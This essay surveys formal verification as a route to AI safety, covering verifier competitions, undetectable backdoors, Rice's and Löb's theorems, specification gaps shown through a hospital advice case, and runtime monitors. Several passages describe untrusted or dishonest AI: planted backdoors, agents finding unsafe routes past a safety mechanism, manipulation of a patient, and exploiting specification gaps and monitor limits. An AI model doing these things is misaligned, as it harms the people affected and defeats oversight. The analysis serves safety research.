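In nine years, verifiers have progressed from ACAS Xu networks to VGG-16, which has about 10,000 times as many parameters. But some current language models have more than a trillion parameters, and they use the transformer design, on which the tools did much worse even though the competition's transformers were tiny. Parameter counts are also a poor guide to difficulty, because the properties being verified differ so much. The safety certificates come closest to what people would want from a component, because they cover every state in the permitted range, not just those near some examples. However,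 the networks they apply to have at most a few thousand parameters and two to six inputs.

Those certificates also require a world model. Another set of cases in the competition concerns whether a small drone remains stable under a neural controller. To keep the mathematics simple, the designers of these cases replaced the drone's physics with a second network trained to imitate it. A proof of stability therefore applies to the real drone only to the extent that the second network is accurate.

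### Robust is not the same as right

Most of the image properties are examples of *local robustness*. The verifier takes one test image and tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every image that differs from it by at most a small amount in each colour value. In the transformer cases the permitted change is 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

A network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust but usually wrong, so researchers also report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images for which the network's label is correct and a verifier has proved it robust. One network in the competition, trained with a method designed to make such proofs easier, labels 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent. A network of the same design trained to withstand changes four times as large reaches only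 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. The best ordinary networks label about 99 per cent of the same test images correctly, so the networks trained for provable robustness make many more mistakes on unaltered images.

Even certified accuracy is only a substitute for the property that matters, which is that the network classifies images correctly. Nobody has formalised that property. A formal definition of which images show a pedestrian would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the network would be unnecessary. People label the test images by hand, and the proofs extend each label only to a tiny region around its image.

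The message filters show how indirect the substitute can become. One filter has to recognise when a user is asking a chatbot whether it's human. To define the property, researchers took a sentence, generated rewordings of it, and used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers. They treated each list as a point, drew the smallest box around the points, and checked whether the filter gives the right answer everywhere inside it. It does in only 418 of the 1,080 cases. The box is meant to represent every sentence with the same meaning, but it may contain points that match no sentence and may leave out wordings that nobody generated. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, which is far larger than the filter.

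An untrusted producer could exploit a network's behavior outside the tested regions. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that someone who trains a network can hide a *backdoor* in it, which lets them change the output by slightly altering any input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find the backdoor by testing in a realistic time, and for some types of network even reading every parameter doesn't help. A robustness proof for a particular image would show that no such alteration to it changes the output. People could demand a proof for each new image and ignore the network's answer when there is none, but a car's camera takes dozens of images a second, and some of these proofs take minutes.

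People would also have to trust the verifier, since most of these tools report a verdict without a proof that a small checker could confirm. Ladner and colleagues list eight of the 13 tools as having given at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, while the worst tool did so 955 times, partly because of a bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. Another tool reported all 200 transformer properties as proved, though the winner could prove only 123. That result may be false, but the designers of those cases had removed most images with a known violation, so a wrong answer of "proved" would rarely be detected.

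Two researchers had Claude Code write Vibecheck, the second-place tool, over two months. It gave no wrong answers in the main part of the competition, but people who don't trust an AI-designed component shouldn't rely on an unproved AI-written verifier either. Researchers have begun to build tools that output a checkable proof, and the organisers hope eventually to require one. Such a proof should also cover the computer's rounding errors, because many of the tools' algorithms assume exact real numbers. The same assumption broke the guarantee of differential privacy.

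### Proofs that use how the network works

A verifier can compute bounds neuron by neuron without an explanation of why the network gives the answers it does. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to use such an explanation. They trained one-layer transformers to return the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, a computer can establish the network's accuracy by trying all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, but each additional number multiplies the work by 64.

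A shorter proof can follow the network's method, which is to give the most weight to the largest number and copy that number to the output. A program can check this by comparing pairs of numbers and then calculating an upper limit on how much the remaining numbers could interfere. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs on 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and more faithful accounts of how it worked led to higher guaranteed accuracy.

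A trained network follows its method only approximately, and its parameters also contain small errors with no apparent pattern. A short proof can't cover each error separately, so it has to assume that they all push the answer in the wrong direction at once. In a deep network, the allowances for these errors would build up from layer to layer until the guarantee was worthless.

In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi, Drori and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their proof took 30 per cent of the time needed to try every input, and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. Trying all 14,400 possible inputs is quick anyway, but the result is valuable because it tests an explanation of the network. Explanations from earlier work gave no useful guarantee.

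These proofs cover accuracy over every possible input, which no proof about photographs has done. This is possible because "the largest number" has a definition. For the same reason, a short program can find the largest number without any errors, so there is no practical reason to train a network for it. ACAS Xu is unusual because its developers had a full table of advice but wanted something smaller. People usually train a network because they can't write down what it should do.

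### What Rice's theorem excludes

A computer can in principle settle any question about the outputs of one of these networks, because there are finitely many inputs and the calculation always ends. There is no such guarantee for an AI that can run without a time limit and write further programs. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

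The proof uses Turing's result about halting. Suppose a program D could determine, for any given program, whether it ever opens a valve. Given a program P and an input w, we can write a new program Q that simulates P on w, ignores the result and then opens the valve. Q opens the valve exactly when P halts on w, so D could be used to determine whether any given program halts. Turing proved that this is impossible, so D can't exist. The same construction works for any other behavioural property that some programs have and others lack.

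Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. If a program has no command that could open a valve, the proof that it never opens the valve is very short. The theorem also allows a decision procedure that sometimes answers "don't know". A proof checker works much like this when it rejects a safe program submitted without a valid proof. The AI writing the program can plan for this by choosing a design it can prove safe. The theorem would be a serious obstacle if people had to judge, without the AI's help, whatever program it wrote.

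### Papers that claim more

Some recent papers use theorems of this kind to argue for limits on safe AGI. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) claims that an AI system can't be accurate, trusted and human-level all at once. It calls a system *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer. A system is *trusted* if people assume it's accurate, and *human-level* if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

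Their argument is easiest to follow for a system A that always finishes its work and is asked whether programs halt. Consider this program:

`G: if A says that G halts, loop for ever; otherwise stop`

1. If A said that G halts, G would loop for ever and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never says so.
2. Since A never says so, G stops.
3. People who assume that A is accurate can go through these two steps and conclude that G halts. A can't say that it does, so A isn't human-level.

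The proof is correct, but it shows less than the paper's title suggests. Under this definition, failing to solve one problem makes a system less than human-level, and the problem used here is a program written to contradict the system that judges it. Running a water plant doesn't require such a program. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their result might not apply to looser definitions, and that these might still be useful in practice.

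In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the much broader claim that no genuinely general AI can have a lasting certificate of safety. Rice's theorem is about unlimited computation, whereas real computers are finite. He accepts that people could in principle check any single finite system exhaustively, though the work might be impossibly long. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether the statement is true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that no general method can certify safety across all possible finite hardware.

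That is also a limit on general methods, not on particular proofs. People often prove results that hold for systems of every finite size. A proof that a sorting program is correct covers lists of every length, and some of Trivet's proofs about compiler rewrites cover integers of every width.

Gumbau Mezquita's next argument is about an AI that rewrites itself. He proves that, under certain conditions, no program can always predict whether a system's next change to itself will preserve a safety property, and notes that this is Rice's theorem again, applied to the change. But a gatekeeper can avoid the need to predict by blocking every change that arrives without an acceptable proof. He discusses this option and grants that the checking stays fast, but objects that the AI would have to stop and wait after each change, and that it would lose safe changes whose proofs were too complex. These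 are real drawbacks that may tempt a developer in a hurry to remove the gatekeeper, but they don't make certification impossible.

He also proves that a verifier which observes a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs can always be fooled by a system that misbehaves only on other inputs. This generalises Dijkstra's point about testing. The result doesn't apply to a proof checker, which works from the program's text rather than samples of its behaviour.

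Melo and colleagues had already proposed a way around Rice's theorem in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They accept that there is no general way to decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy a given standard. They propose building AI systems only from operations already proved to meet the standard, in a way that guarantees the whole system will halt. Rice's theorem does allow this, but what is proved of the parts may not carry over to the whole. A program that reads private files may be harmless by itself, and so may one that sends messages, but together they can leak the files. Building from proved parts works for properties that still hold when the parts are combined, as memory safety does when every part respects the same rules, but harmlessness in general is not such a property. Halting adds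 little, since a program can do a lot of damage before it stops.

### An AI that approves its successor

In Panigrahy and Sharan's argument, the system A can't assume, as people do, that A is accurate. If it did, it would conclude that G halts, say so and be wrong. A similar restriction on self-trust makes it harder for an AI to prove its successor safe.

Suppose an AI takes an action only if it can prove the action safe in some theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule but is better at finding proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) showed in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* that the AI can't justify approving this successor within T, even though it already relies on T for its own actions.

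The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "T proves P". The theorem is:

`if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P`

The statement □P → P means that if T proves P, then P is true. Anyone who trusts T believes this for every P. But according to Löb, T can prove it only for those P that it can prove anyway. The theorem follows from a result of Gödel's, that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency:

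1. Suppose T proves □P → P. Then T also proves the reverse form: if P is false, T doesn't prove P.
2. Add the axiom "P is false" to T, and call the new theory T′. T′ proves that T doesn't prove P.
3. A contradiction in T′ would amount to a proof of P in T. T′ can establish this link, so it proves that T′ has no contradiction.
4. By Gödel's result, only an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency. T′ is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves P.

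Now apply this to the successor. Let safe(b) be the statement that action b is safe.

1. The AI knows the successor's rule: if the successor does b, then □safe(b).
2. To approve the successor, the AI needs to prove that if the successor does b, then safe(b).
3. The missing link is □safe(b) → safe(b), for every action b that the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this link only for actions that T can already prove safe.

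The AI would have to prove in advance that each possible action is safe. If it could do that, it would have little need for a successor better at finding proofs.

The AI can approve a successor that relies on a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T with the added assumption that everything T proves is true. An AI that reasons in T₁ can trust the proofs of a successor that uses T, but not of one that uses T₁. Adding such an assumption a hundred times gives T₁₀₀. An AI that started with T₁₀₀ could approve a successor that used T₉₉, which could approve one that used T₉₈, and so on until the hundredth successor used T. Each AI would have to use a weaker theory than its maker did, which fits poorly with the aim of building systems that improve.

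### Why a checked component avoids the obstacle

None of this affects someone who receives a valve controller with a proof. The theorem is about one finished program, and its proof comes with the program. Once the checker has accepted the proof, T has proved P itself, so nobody needs □P → P to derive it. People still have to believe that what T proves is true, but they assume this as part of the trusted base and don't have to prove it in T.

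A successor can also be a finished component, such as a new collision-avoidance network. An AI that designed this network could prove in T that it satisfies the ten rules, because the proof is about a fixed calculation. Löb's theorem is an obstacle only when the safety argument depends on proofs that the successor hasn't found yet.

The case is harder when the successor can choose its own actions but must submit a proof for each one to a gatekeeper. People who trust T can accept this arrangement. For the reason just given, the AI that designed the successor can't prove in T that everything the gatekeeper lets through is safe, but people don't need that proof from it. The problem would return if the AI were allowed to replace the gatekeeper and had to justify the replacement.

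Researchers have partly overcome the obstacle in several ways. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff put an unspecified whole number into the AI's rules, and each successor uses the same rules with the number reduced by one. Because the number has no stated value, the line of successors has no fixed end. They said their methods, including this one, only partly addressed the underlying puzzle, and they left open how an AI that reasons with probabilities should judge a successor. In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a related idea in a proof assistant.

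*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) replaces proof with probability. Its method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved, and in the long run it comes to trust its own later estimates. If it learns that it will later give a statement a probability above 90 per cent, it gives the statement roughly that probability now. Löb's theorem rules out this kind of self-trust for proofs. But the method is far too slow to run on real problems, and it doesn't address how a system should choose which successor to build.

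There is still no generally accepted solution. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of this work took place, turned mainly to policy and public communication in 2024, and only a few researchers have continued. The problem also doesn't closely match current practice, because today's AI systems don't choose their actions by proving them safe. When developers use one model to help build the next, they judge the new model mostly by testing it. To replace those tests with a proof, they would first need a formal statement of what it means for a general-purpose AI to be safe.

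## When the task is too open-ended to specify

Nobody has written such a statement. *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification* (Dougherty, 2021), a forum post for people considering training in the subject, describes three possible futures. In *formally specifiable safety*, people write down what safety means and find a version that a computer can work with. In *informally specifiable safety*, they write it down in mathematics or philosophy but never find a computable version. In *nonspecifiable safety*, they never write it down. Dougherty had whole AI systems in mind, but the division is just as useful for single tasks.

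Publishing statistics without exposing anyone's records can be formally specified, because differential privacy expresses the requirement as an inequality that SampCert's proofs can establish for a real program. This task also shows that a vague concept can become specifiable. "Don't reveal anything about the people in the database" sounded hopelessly vague until cryptographers found one part of it that they could state exactly. Verification offers everything described so far for tasks like this.

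For safety that can be specified informally, Dougherty's post quotes a theorem that the computer scientist Stuart Russell would like to prove one day. Roughly, the theorem is that a machine built in a certain way will, with very high probability, behave almost as well for humans as any machine with the same resources could. Mathematicians could prove this about an idealised machine if they had a function that measures how good each outcome is for humans. But nobody can compute that function, so a proof checker can't apply the theorem to an actual program. Verification can still help with the idealised proof, and with narrower conditions that a real machine would have to meet.

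Dougherty wasn't sure that tasks too open-ended to specify are a separate category from formally specifiable ones. Some may lack a precise specification only because the tools for writing one are too laborious, and AI has made those tools much easier to use since 2021. But better tools don't supply a missing definition of what is good for humans.

Probably no one can formally specify what makes a joke cruel. A proof can still establish that a joke-telling program never opens the user's files, even though it can't establish that the program tells only kind jokes. In a comment on *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, a researcher who builds testing tools wrote that rough properties are worth writing down even without proofs. Writing them down clarifies people's thinking, and a computer can then search for cases that violate them.

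Dougherty ended up pessimistic about formal verification as a way to prevent AI catastrophes. He asked advocates of the approach for a plausible scenario in which the outcome depends on whether a program meets its specification. Some of the other concerns in his post, such as the labour that proofs take, are now out of date, but the question of who writes the specification, and how well, still applies.

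### Advising a patient

Suppose a hospital asks an AI to "advise this patient without manipulating her". She has a heart condition and can choose between tablets and an operation. Of 100 people like her, 20 die within five years if they take the tablets and 10 if they have the operation, including 5 who die during it. The hospital tries to write a specification for the AI's advice, beginning with truth:

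`for every sentence s in the advice:  s is in the hospital's database of accepted facts`

This specification permits an AI to tell her that the operation kills 5 people in 100 and then stop. That statement is true, but it could easily frighten her away from the treatment that would halve her risk. The specification also forbids some good advice, such as "You live alone, so the first weeks at home will be hard" or "I don't know", because neither statement is in any database.

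The obvious repair is to require the whole picture:

`for every treatment t and every known effect e of t:  the advice states e and its probability`

Now the AI has to mention the deaths that the operation prevents. But it can still choose the wording, and people are more willing to have an operation when told that 95 in 100 patients survive than when told that 5 in 100 die. It can also mention one risk ten times, or put the important one on page 30 after a list of minor risks such as rashes. The specification also forbids any answer short enough for a worried patient to read, and requires the AI to tell her the odds even if she has asked not to hear them. The hospital could go on to specify the wording, order and length, but its staff would then have written a leaflet themselves and wouldn't need the AI.

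A third attempt looks at the effect of the advice instead of the text. Let choice(a) be what she decides after hearing advice a, and let choice* be what she would decide if she had all the facts and plenty of time to think:

`choice(a) = choice*`

An AI can meet this specification by terrifying a patient into an operation she would have chosen anyway, which most people would call manipulation. It can also fail to meet the specification after giving honest advice, if the patient is tired that day or finds the options so close that she might choose either.

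Nobody can observe choice*, so the proof would need a model of how the patient reacts to sentences. An AI with a good model of this would be very well equipped to manipulate her. One alternative is a cautious model, like the one for the heated tank. A reader of Ammann's 2025 reply to critics asked her how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. It would have to include every reaction that a patient might have to a sentence. Some patients panic at harmless remarks, so the model would reject nearly all advice.

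The three attempts specify truth, completeness and a good outcome instead of manipulation, because those are easier to describe. Manipulation seems to depend on how the advice influences her, especially whether it engages her reasoning or bypasses it. Philosophers have proposed definitions along these lines but still disagree about them. The methods for testing a specification show where each attempt fails, using examples anyone can understand, but they don't show what the hospital should write next.

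### Why the gaps multiply

The most dangerous gaps in a specification are harms that it doesn't mention and so doesn't forbid. There are more of them when the AI has more actions to choose from. Suppose each possible action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing some harm that nobody thought of. If the AI can only choose among 16 valve settings, the chance that at least one of them does such harm is about 1.6 per cent. If it can choose among a million actions, about a thousand of them will do such harm. An AI that was looking for a harmful action would then almost certainly find one, as with the thousand designs that met the same specification.

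Combinations make the task even harder to specify. An assistant with 10 software tools can use them in 45 pairs, and one with 100 tools can use them in 4,950. Any pair might do something that neither tool does alone. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 strings of 100 words. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones for anyone to review.

An AI that can act in more ways can also cause more kinds of harm. The specification for a valve controller doesn't have to mention money, reputations or private letters, because the controller can't affect them. The specification for an assistant with a bank account and an email address has to cover all three and much else. People are bad at listing possible harms because they take it for granted that others will avoid most of them. For example, a hospital doesn't usually tell a new receptionist not to sell the appointment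 book.

One experiment that Dantas and colleagues review suggests that AI agents can get around an incomplete list of forbidden actions. The agents carried out transactions for customers while a safety mechanism blocked 94 per cent of their unsafe actions. In most settings they still completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody had replicated the result when Dantas and colleagues wrote, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

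### Is every specification of harm incomplete?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to show that no one can ever specify harm completely, however much data they have and however clever their methods. The argument uses information theory. Let O be the truth about whether a given piece of advice is harmful. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain this is before anyone looks, and it is 1 bit if half of all possible answers are harmful. Let V be the specification's verdict on the same piece of advice. The *mutual information* I(O; V) is the number of bits by which the verdict reduces the uncertainty about O. With the letters slightly changed, the theorem is:

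`if H(O) > 0, then I(O; V) < H(O)`

In words, if it's at all uncertain which answers are harmful, the specification's verdict always leaves some of that uncertainty.

*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), a short companion paper, derives this from the data processing inequality and the *externality* of harm. The data processing inequality is a standard result that processing data can't add information to it. Externality means that something outside the specification determines what counts as harmful.

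The standard result shows that I(O; V) can't exceed H(O), but it allows them to be equal. Externality in the ordinary sense doesn't rule out equality either. Whether a fair coin landed heads is a fact outside any report about it, and its entropy before the toss is 1 bit. If someone watches the coin and reports it correctly every time, the mutual information is also 1 bit. To show that I(O; V) is strictly less than H(O), one has to assume that the specification leaves some cases unsettled, which is what the theorem was supposed to prove. *What is Harm?* gives only a sketch of the proof and labels its further claims as conjectures.

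Young argues that harm is not like the coin, citing philosophers who held that the meaning of such words can't be reduced to rules. Young also points out that medicine hasn't fully specified harm after millennia of trying. The hospital's three attempts suggest the same thing. This is decent evidence that a complete specification is out of reach, but it doesn't prove that one is impossible.

Even if every specification of harm is incomplete, some are much safer than others. Young proposes measuring a specification's quality by the ratio I(O; V) / H(O), which is 1 for a complete specification. For example, we can compare four specifications on 100 possible answers to the patient, 50 harmful and 50 harmless.

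| Specification | Harmful answers it permits | Harmless answers it forbids | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| right every time | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 |
| wrong every time | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 1 |
| right nine times in ten | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.53 |
| very cautious | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0.11 |

The ratio measures how much information a specification's verdicts give about whether answers are harmful. A specification that is wrong every time therefore gets a perfect score, because anyone who knew it was always wrong could reverse its verdicts. A very cautious specification that rejects every answer gets the lowest score, although it never permits a harmful one. A hospital cares more about which mistakes the specification makes.

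*NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2026) concerns an AI that checks whether it has interpreted its own rules correctly. If the rules contain 30 ambiguous terms with two meanings each, there are about a billion ways to read them, and no known method finds a consistent reading quickly in every case. Like the similar result about neural networks, this result concerns the hardest cases. It also matters little for a component with a proof, because people settle the formal statement themselves and don't rely on the AI's understanding of it.

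### Forbidding more than necessary

A cautious specification, like the one in the last row of the table, is the usual way round the problem. Ammann says that the Guaranteed Safe AI approach will often avoid specifying everything people want, and instead mark out which situations a system must not enter in a particular setting. Engineers then have a *reach-avoid problem*. If G is a set of goal states and U is a set of unsafe ones, the specification is:

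`the system reaches a state in G, and is never in U on the way`

Ammann names electrical grids among the applications that suit the approach. After a blackout, for example, G could be the states in which every district has power, and U the states in which some line carries more than its limit. An AI works out the order in which to close the switches and proves that no line is ever overloaded. If the engineers aren't sure of the true limits, they can start U at 90 per cent of the official limits.

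That margin may make the goal impossible. If one district can get power only through a line that has to run at 95 per cent, no plan meets the specification, and the district's residents have no power until someone relaxes U. The specification also permits anything outside U, so it allows a plan that restores power to the hospital last. The engineers could rule that out too, if they remembered to. They have a fair chance of listing what matters in a grid, because engineers have run grids for over a century and the AI can only operate switches.

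For the patient, the simplest cautious specification is that the AI may only answer each question by choosing one of 40 short leaflets written by doctors. She then never reads a sentence that a doctor hasn't approved. But the AI can still give her the frightening leaflet every time, and each choice among 40 carries a little over 5 bits of information. The leaflets also won't cover questions the doctors didn't expect, and those are the ones where she most needs advice.

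Young proposes limiting what a machine can physically do, as an alternative to writing better specifications. A circuit breaker trips when the current is too high, whatever the software commands, and a robot's hardware could similarly cap its speed, force and reach. This is a good idea for a robot that lifts patients out of bed, because a motor too weak to break a rib makes one kind of harm impossible without anyone having to define harm. Physical limits would not stop an AI adviser from manipulating someone, since manipulation takes no force.

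### Proving that there is a way back

Another method is to prove that the system can always get back to safety, and leave the rest of its behaviour unverified. In her reply to critics, Ammann describes the *black-box simplex* design, which has two controllers. The advanced one may be an AI that nobody understands. The baseline controller is simple and cautious, and does little except return the system to safety. A small checking program switches control between them.

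For example, a driverless cart in a warehouse might be 20 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 4 metres per second. The baseline controller only brakes, which slows the cart by 2 metres per second every second, so the cart needs v²/4 metres to stop from a speed of v. The cart's state is *recoverable* if that distance is less than the distance to the wall. Once a second, the advanced controller proposes a command.

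1. The AI proposes to accelerate by 2 metres per second. A second later the cart would be doing 6 metres per second, 15 metres from the wall. Braking from there takes 9 metres, so the new state is recoverable and the checking program allows the command.
2. The AI proposes the same again. The cart would then be doing 8 metres per second, 8 metres from the wall, and would need 16 metres to stop. The checking program rejects the command.
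3. The baseline controller takes over at 6 metres per second and brakes. The cart stops 6 metres short of the wall.
4. Once the cart is still, the AI can propose commands again, and the program checks each one in the same way.

A program that checked only for a collision in the next second would have allowed the second command, because the cart would still have been 8 metres from the wall. By then nothing could have prevented the crash. Ammann's version checks at least two steps ahead, which leaves time to switch.

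The proof covers the baseline controller and the checking program, so nobody has to verify the AI or define good driving. Each check looks only a second or two ahead. The engineers still need correct assumptions about the brakes and about what could be in the cart's way. For example, they can't assume the wall is the nearest thing the cart could hit if a person may step into the aisle.

The design needs a baseline that can undo or at least stop the harm. A hospital could use it to let an AI book appointments, because staff can cancel a booking. If the AI advises patients, the closest baseline is to hand the conversation to a doctor, but that doesn't make the patient forget what she has heard. The checking program would also need to test whether a conversation is still recoverable, so somebody would have to specify when a patient has been manipulated too far for a doctor to correct.

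### Smaller tasks and shorter runs

People can often split an open-ended task into parts, some of which have specifications. The hospital could commission a component that calculates doses and never exceeds the maximum for the patient's weight and kidney function. Other components could check her drugs against a list of dangerous combinations or calculate survival figures from published trials. An AI could deliver each component with a proof that it meets its specification.

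Something still has to decide which components to run, with what inputs, and what to tell her about the results. Those decisions are most of what a doctor means by advice, and none of the proofs cover them. The dose calculator can correctly calculate the dose of a drug she doesn't need. Unlike the water tank, this task has no formal requirement that the components could together be proved to meet.

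Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took the idea of splitting much further in a thought experiment. A person answers a question by doing a little work and passing smaller questions to AI assistants, which do the same until each question is trivial. But choosing the smaller questions always requires judging what matters. If nobody asks whether the patient lives alone, correct answers to all the other questions won't reveal the omission.

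People can also limit the damage with the short deployments that Dalrymple and colleagues suggested. Without a specification, however, they can't use a proof to decide whether to renew a deployment. They have to judge whether the system has behaved well, and they will miss things. Suppose the AI advises 2,000 patients in a week and manipulates one in a thousand. Doctors who read 200 of the conversations have only an 18 per cent chance of seeing a bad one, and they might not recognise it. A one-week deployment would still limit the harm to about two patients before the check.

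Automatic monitoring during the run can catch more, but only what someone has set the monitor to detect. Dantas and colleagues report one study of household agents in which monitoring cut unsafe actions by about 65 per cent. They also say such monitors' guarantees cover only single actions or short stretches, while an adviser could build up its influence over months.

### Leaving conversation out

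Ammann doesn't consider Guaranteed Safe AI a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. She wants to use it where the science is solid and small causes don't have wildly unpredictable effects. She also excludes tasks that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out. A grid operator can predict the demand from a million homes without knowing when anyone will boil a kettle, but an adviser to a single patient can't rely on averages in this way.

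The exclusion is partly deliberate. Ammann is concerned with AI systems so capable that they may be able to model and exploit human psychology, which could make it unsafe for people to talk to them at all. Under her scheme, such a system would stay contained and deliver things like grid plans. It would not take on the hospital's request, so the patient would have to see someone else.

Hatfield-Dodds, the Anthropic researcher who doubts the whole programme, replied that its supporters leave out open domains such as natural language when they discuss feasibility, but justify the work by saying that current and near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. Much of that AI is conversational. He granted that different people often make the two arguments. The criticism is fair against anyone who presents the method as a way to make AI assistants safe. It applies less to Ammann, who says the method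 is not a solution to all AI risk. She also points out that other approaches have to state what people want too, and usually do so less explicitly.

### Is judging easier than producing?

Without a specification, people can still judge whether an AI's work is good. Companies already train language models this way, by rewarding the answers that people prefer. This works as long as people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can produce one.

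*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) argued that people can evaluate work they could not produce themselves, and that experience in almost every field of research and development supports this. In an online exchange the same year, Christiano gave everyday examples. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. He also said he can tell whether software is useful to him without being able to write it.

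John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, answered that reviewing is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. If missing an error meant a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review a paper. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write one either. He thought delegating work to an AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching a bad result. That seems right for many small jobs when people can repair the damage from a bad one, but wrong for a single irreversible decision, especially if the AI can tell which flaws its reviewers tend to miss.

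They also disagreed about software security. Wentworth thought it easier to write secure software than to verify that a given program is secure. Christiano agreed about arbitrary programs, but said that people can easily confirm a security flaw once it is pointed out, so an AI critic could search for flaws. He had looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking programs that do something malicious, and found that laypeople could quickly see the trick when shown it. Wentworth wasn't reassured, because he thought people would mostly fail to notice any flaws they couldn't recognise even after an explanation, so not having seen such flaws is weak evidence that there are none. He also said that juries often decide wrongly after hearing lawyers argue both sides.

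Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take an expert an hour to confirm after someone has pointed them out, then ten hours, then a hundred, which is a better test than trading examples. His view gains support if the hard cases are rare even when capable people or AI systems try to construct them.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) traces most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to this one question, though his account of Christiano's view is a best guess. He claims that if he researched almost any object in his house, such as his keyboard, chair, carpet or refrigerator, he would find a flaw that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers don't fix such flaws because buyers don't look for them. He expects alignment research delegated to AI to have similar unnoticed flaws, because the people delegating it don't know what to pay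 attention to.

Several readers objected that the everyday cases favour Christiano. Anyone can tell that a water bottle doesn't leak, or that a chair is comfortable, without knowing how to make one. Wentworth replied that he has often noticed a sore neck hours after sitting down, and only then worked out that the desk and screen were badly placed. Buyers can easily get the qualities they know how to check, but those are rarely all the qualities that matter. For a dangerous AI, he added, one necessary quality that nobody can check would be enough to make delegation fail. Some flaws take much longer to show. One reader listed inventions whose problems emerged only after they went on sale, including hydrogenated vegetable oil, which was sold for decades before its harm to the heart became clear.

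Wentworth had earlier applied the refrigerator example to proofs. He wants the refrigerator that is best for him by his own long-term values, but he has no idea how to write that down as a formal condition. If an AI gave him a proof that a certain model was the best, he still couldn't rely on it, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about them. A reader answered that this isn't a hard problem in the mathematical sense, because it isn't yet a mathematical problem. That is true, but it doesn't help the buyer. A proof checker makes judging a proof far easier than producing one once people have stated the theorem, but Wentworth doesn't know how to state his.

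The patient's case is harder than the refrigerator case because the AI's advice may already have affected her judgement. If the AI has manipulated her skilfully, she will say that it was very helpful. A doctor who reads the transcript is better placed to judge, and another AI could help by acting as a critic, as Christiano suggests. If the critic points out that the adviser described the operation by how many patients die and the tablets by how many survive, the doctor can confirm it in a minute. A hundred small nudges over six months, each defensible, would be much harder to confirm. With enough patients, the hospital could find out whether those advised by the AI choose differently from similar patients advised by a doctor, but not which group received better advice.

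## Judging how much safety verified components would buy

When people can write a specification, they can also estimate roughly how much risk remains after the proof has passed. A component with an accepted proof can fail its purpose only if the checker accepted a bad proof, the specification allowed something people didn't want, or an assumption about the world was false. The chance of failure is therefore at most the sum of those three chances:

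`P(failure) ≤ P(checker wrong) + P(specification wrong) + P(world assumptions wrong)`

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chances are 0.0001, 5 and 2 per cent. The component's chance of failure is then at most about 7 per cent. This limit holds even if the errors tend to occur together, because any overlap makes the true chance smaller. Making the checker a thousand times more reliable lowers the limit from 7.0001 per cent to 7.0000001 per cent. Halving the chance of a mistake in the specification lowers it to about 4.5 per cent, so the people responsible for this component should spend any extra money on testing the specification.

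A proof lowers this limit more when people have less trust in the program's producer. Without a proof, the chance that the program violates its specification replaces the checker's term in the sum. For a well-tested program from careful engineers, that chance might be 1 per cent, so a proof would lower the limit from 8 per cent to 7. For a program from an untrusted AI, it might be 50 per cent, so a proof would lower the limit from 57 per cent to 7.

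But the 5 per cent figure also depends on the producer. A dishonest AI would look for harmful designs that the specification permits, and could pick one that fails under exactly the conditions the engineers misjudged. So a failure rate measured on verified components from honest producers may not hold for components from an untrusted one.

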